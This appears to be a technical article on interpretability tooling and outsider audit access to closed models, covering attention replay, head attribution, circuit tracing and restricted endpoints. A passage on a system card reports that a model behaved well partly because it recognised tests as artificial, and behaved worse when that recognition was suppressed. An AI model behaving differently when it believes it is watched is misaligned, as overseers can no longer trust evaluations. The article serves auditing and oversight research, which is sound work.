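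Even with the right tokens, small numerical differences can appear because prefill and decode often use different kernels, which add numbers in different orders. The order can matter because computers round their results. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice has no effect, but adding 2 at once gives 2,050. These differences usually have a tiny effect on attention. The effect can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many MLPs, because a small difference may change which MLPs receive the token.

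Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, can cause larger errors. In the original example, if quantisation lowered the score for "Anna" from 2 to 1.8, its weight would fall from 0.665 to 0.619. The replay should use the same quantisation as the original, including for the KV cache if the serving software compresses it.

A different model version can change the attention patterns completely, and a different software version can cause errors that are harder to notice. Dumas reports that an update to the Transformers library changed the format of layer outputs for Qwen and Llama models, which introduced silent bugs into many experiments. TransformerLens reimplements each model, so its results can differ slightly from the original model's.

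If the original service returned log-probabilities, the researcher can compare them with those from the replay. Close agreement over hundreds of tokens is strong evidence that the replay used the same model and tokens. If the values suddenly diverge at one token, the cause is probably at or just before it.

Users of a closed model can save its visible tokens but have no copy of the model to replay them through. The provider could replay a disputed reply months later if it had kept all the tokens, including the hidden ones, and the exact model version.

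### Rebuilding one head's pattern

A replay with eager attention computes every head's pattern. A researcher who needs only one or two patterns can instead run the model with FlashAttention, save the vectors that enter one attention layer, and compute those patterns afterwards.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes a single head's attention pattern while a model controls a robot. The model, π0.5, takes camera images and written instructions and produces movements. The method saves the attention layer's inputs, multiplies them by the query and key matrices, adds the position information and applies softmax. This took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 milliseconds for the model to produce its next set of eight actions.

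The position step is easy to overlook. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0), they are two positions apart, and the rotation is 30 degrees per position. After rotation, their dot product is the cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.5, but a researcher who left out the rotation would get 1.

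Park and colleagues compute softmax over the image tokens only, so their weights show how a head divides its attention within the image, not how much it gives to the image as a whole. Computing softmax over only "Anna" and "lost" in the same way would give them weights of 0.881 and 0.119 instead of 0.665 and 0.090. The ratio is right, but leaving out "her" inflates both weights. To get the true weights, a researcher needs either all the keys or the one number per query that FlashAttention can save.

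The partial pattern was good enough to identify the object the robot was reaching for, and the researchers treated everything else as an obstacle. They chose the attention head after four trial runs. With moving obstacles, robots using this method hit something in 27% of runs on average, compared with 71% for a system that located the obstacle only at the start. Some of the improvement came from tracking the objects' positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of attention.

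Saving inputs also takes far less memory than saving patterns. For a 16,384-token text, the inputs to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up 134 megabytes, while the patterns of its 32 heads would take 8.6 gigabytes. Saving only the queries and keys of a single head, which is roughly what the vLLM Hook plug-in does, takes about 8 megabytes. In Llama models, queries and keys come from separate modules, so an NNsight user can read them even if the attention kernel never stores the attention patterns.

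### Turning attention into predictions of influence

Researchers who have the attention patterns still need to know which heads matter. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents VSTREAM, which uses attention to estimate how much each part of an image influenced a model's reasoning.

Once fitted, VSTREAM can estimate the influence of an image region from the attention weights alone, without blocking attention to it. To fit it, researchers first measured the true influence by blocking all attention to random combinations of regions and recording how the log-probability of the model's original words changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They then fitted a linear model with one coefficient for each attention head, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

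The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The middle column gives the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of image regions.

| Method | Rank correlation | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Average attention over all heads | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the model | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 0.024 |

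Average attention was barely better than random scores, but the same weights became useful once Kang and colleagues learned how much each head mattered. An estimator trained on one kind of task usually kept 75% to 90% of its accuracy on another, so it makes sense to include examples of the target task in the training data.

The speed figure applies only if the attention weights already exist. With FlashAttention, the software would have to recompute them first. VSTREAM also needs the weights of every head, so Park and colleagues' 0.8 milliseconds for a single head is not a good estimate of the extra time.

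### Tracing circuits in a browser

NNsight gives researchers a model's internal values but doesn't assemble them into a circuit. For that, they can use circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also introduced a version on the website Neuronpedia, where users can generate an attribution graph from a prompt and share it. Both work on open-weight models, not on Claude.

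To use circuit-tracer, a researcher needs a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs with more interpretable features. The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama 1B and Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For other models, the researcher has to train transcoders first, which is expensive. Neuronpedia offered Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B when the paper appeared in November 2025.

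By default, the program explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. It returns a graph of the direct effects between input tokens, features, errors and outputs. Users then remove weak connections, group similar features and label them, often by hand. Longer text activates more features, so graphs for later tokens take longer to compute.

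Hanna and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" to test Gemma-2 2B. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". They then multiplied the Texas features by −4, increased the California features to ten times their original value, and ran a slightly reworded prompt:

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
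|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44% | 9% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30% |

The change in the answer supports the idea that the model identifies the state before its capital. But these edits are much larger than the features' normal variations, so they don't show how much the model relies on those features in ordinary use.

Neither tool explained attention patterns as of November 2025. Both freeze the patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Hanna and colleagues list QK attributions as a possible addition.

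### Analysis by the companies themselves

AI companies can already inspect their closed models in these ways. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could also offer outsiders an interface like NDIF's without releasing the weights. For now, outsiders mostly depend on the results companies choose to publish.

Some of these results appear in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported finding internal features that respond to fake or suspicious scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the situation was artificial. Outsiders could not have learned this through a text API, but readers of the card can't repeat the experiment, try other prompts or see the analyses Anthropic left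 out.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a system's inputs and outputs can't study its parts separately and learn little about the causes of its failures. They recommended giving auditors access to internal values, the ability to fine-tune the model, and documents about how the company built and tested it. They also discussed ways to protect company secrets, including restricted interfaces, secure sites and legal agreements.

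More recent proposals try to define how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, partly in response to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor.

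Actual arrangements have been more modest. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to the model's reasoning and some background information about the model. Such access lets evaluators see tokens that ordinary users can't, which helps with one of the main obstacles to circuit tracing. But it doesn't show which of those tokens the model used for its answer.

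### What a restricted attention endpoint would have to return

A company could build an endpoint (a single function of an API) for approved researchers that returns selected attention patterns. The pattern alone would be of limited use, so the endpoint would need to provide several other things:

| What to return | Why a researcher needs it |
|---|---|
| Token numbers and positions, with labels for hidden sections | To match each weight to a token |
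| Complete rows for chosen heads and positions, or the total of any missing weights | To avoid mistaking part of a row for the whole |
| The size or direction of what the head moved | To tell a large weight from a large contribution |
| Log-probabilities of the original tokens | To check the replay and measure the effect of changes |
| Exact model version and number format | To repeat the experiment |
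| An option to block attention or change a feature | To test whether a head or feature caused the output |

The last option matters most for circuit tracing. Without it, users could still delete parts of many prompts and compare the effects with the attention weights to learn which heads predict influence, but they couldn't test a particular head.

The endpoint could protect hidden reasoning by returning a separate attention weight for each visible token and one total for all the hidden ones. If that total were 0.65, the researcher would know that the head attended mostly to the reasoning, but not which step it attended to. An auditor investigating the reasoning would need the weight for each hidden token and the text of the reasoning, perhaps at a secure site.

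Protecting the model's parameters is harder, because many precise attention weights could help someone reconstruct its queries and keys. Rounding the weights gives little protection. If the endpoint rounded 0.665 and 0.090 to 0.67 and 0.09, an attacker would estimate the difference between the two scores as 2.01 instead of 2. Rounding would also hurt honest researchers by turning many small weights into zero. Limiting the number of rows, approving users and logging their requests would probably work better. The company could also follow NDIF's example and run the researcher's analysis on its own servers, returning only the final measurements.

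Such an endpoint would let outsiders test specific claims about a closed model. If a developer reported in a system card that certain features made the model recognise a test, an evaluator could suppress those features on new prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Evaluators could also check whether a circuit found in an open-weight surrogate exists in the closed model.

Auditors would still have to trust that the endpoint was running the same model as the public service. Sending identical prompts to both and comparing the log-probabilities would catch many differences, if the public service returned them, but it wouldn't prove that the attention weights were genuine. To check the weights, auditors would have to inspect the software and the model on the company's own machines.

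### Full access without a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team can read and change anything inside Claude, but Lindsey's December 2026 update reports that even with this access, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

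Outside evaluators with a few weeks and a restricted interface would be unlikely to explain more of a model than its developer can. They would learn more by checking a small number of important claims, such as whether a model's stated reason for refusing a request affected the refusal.
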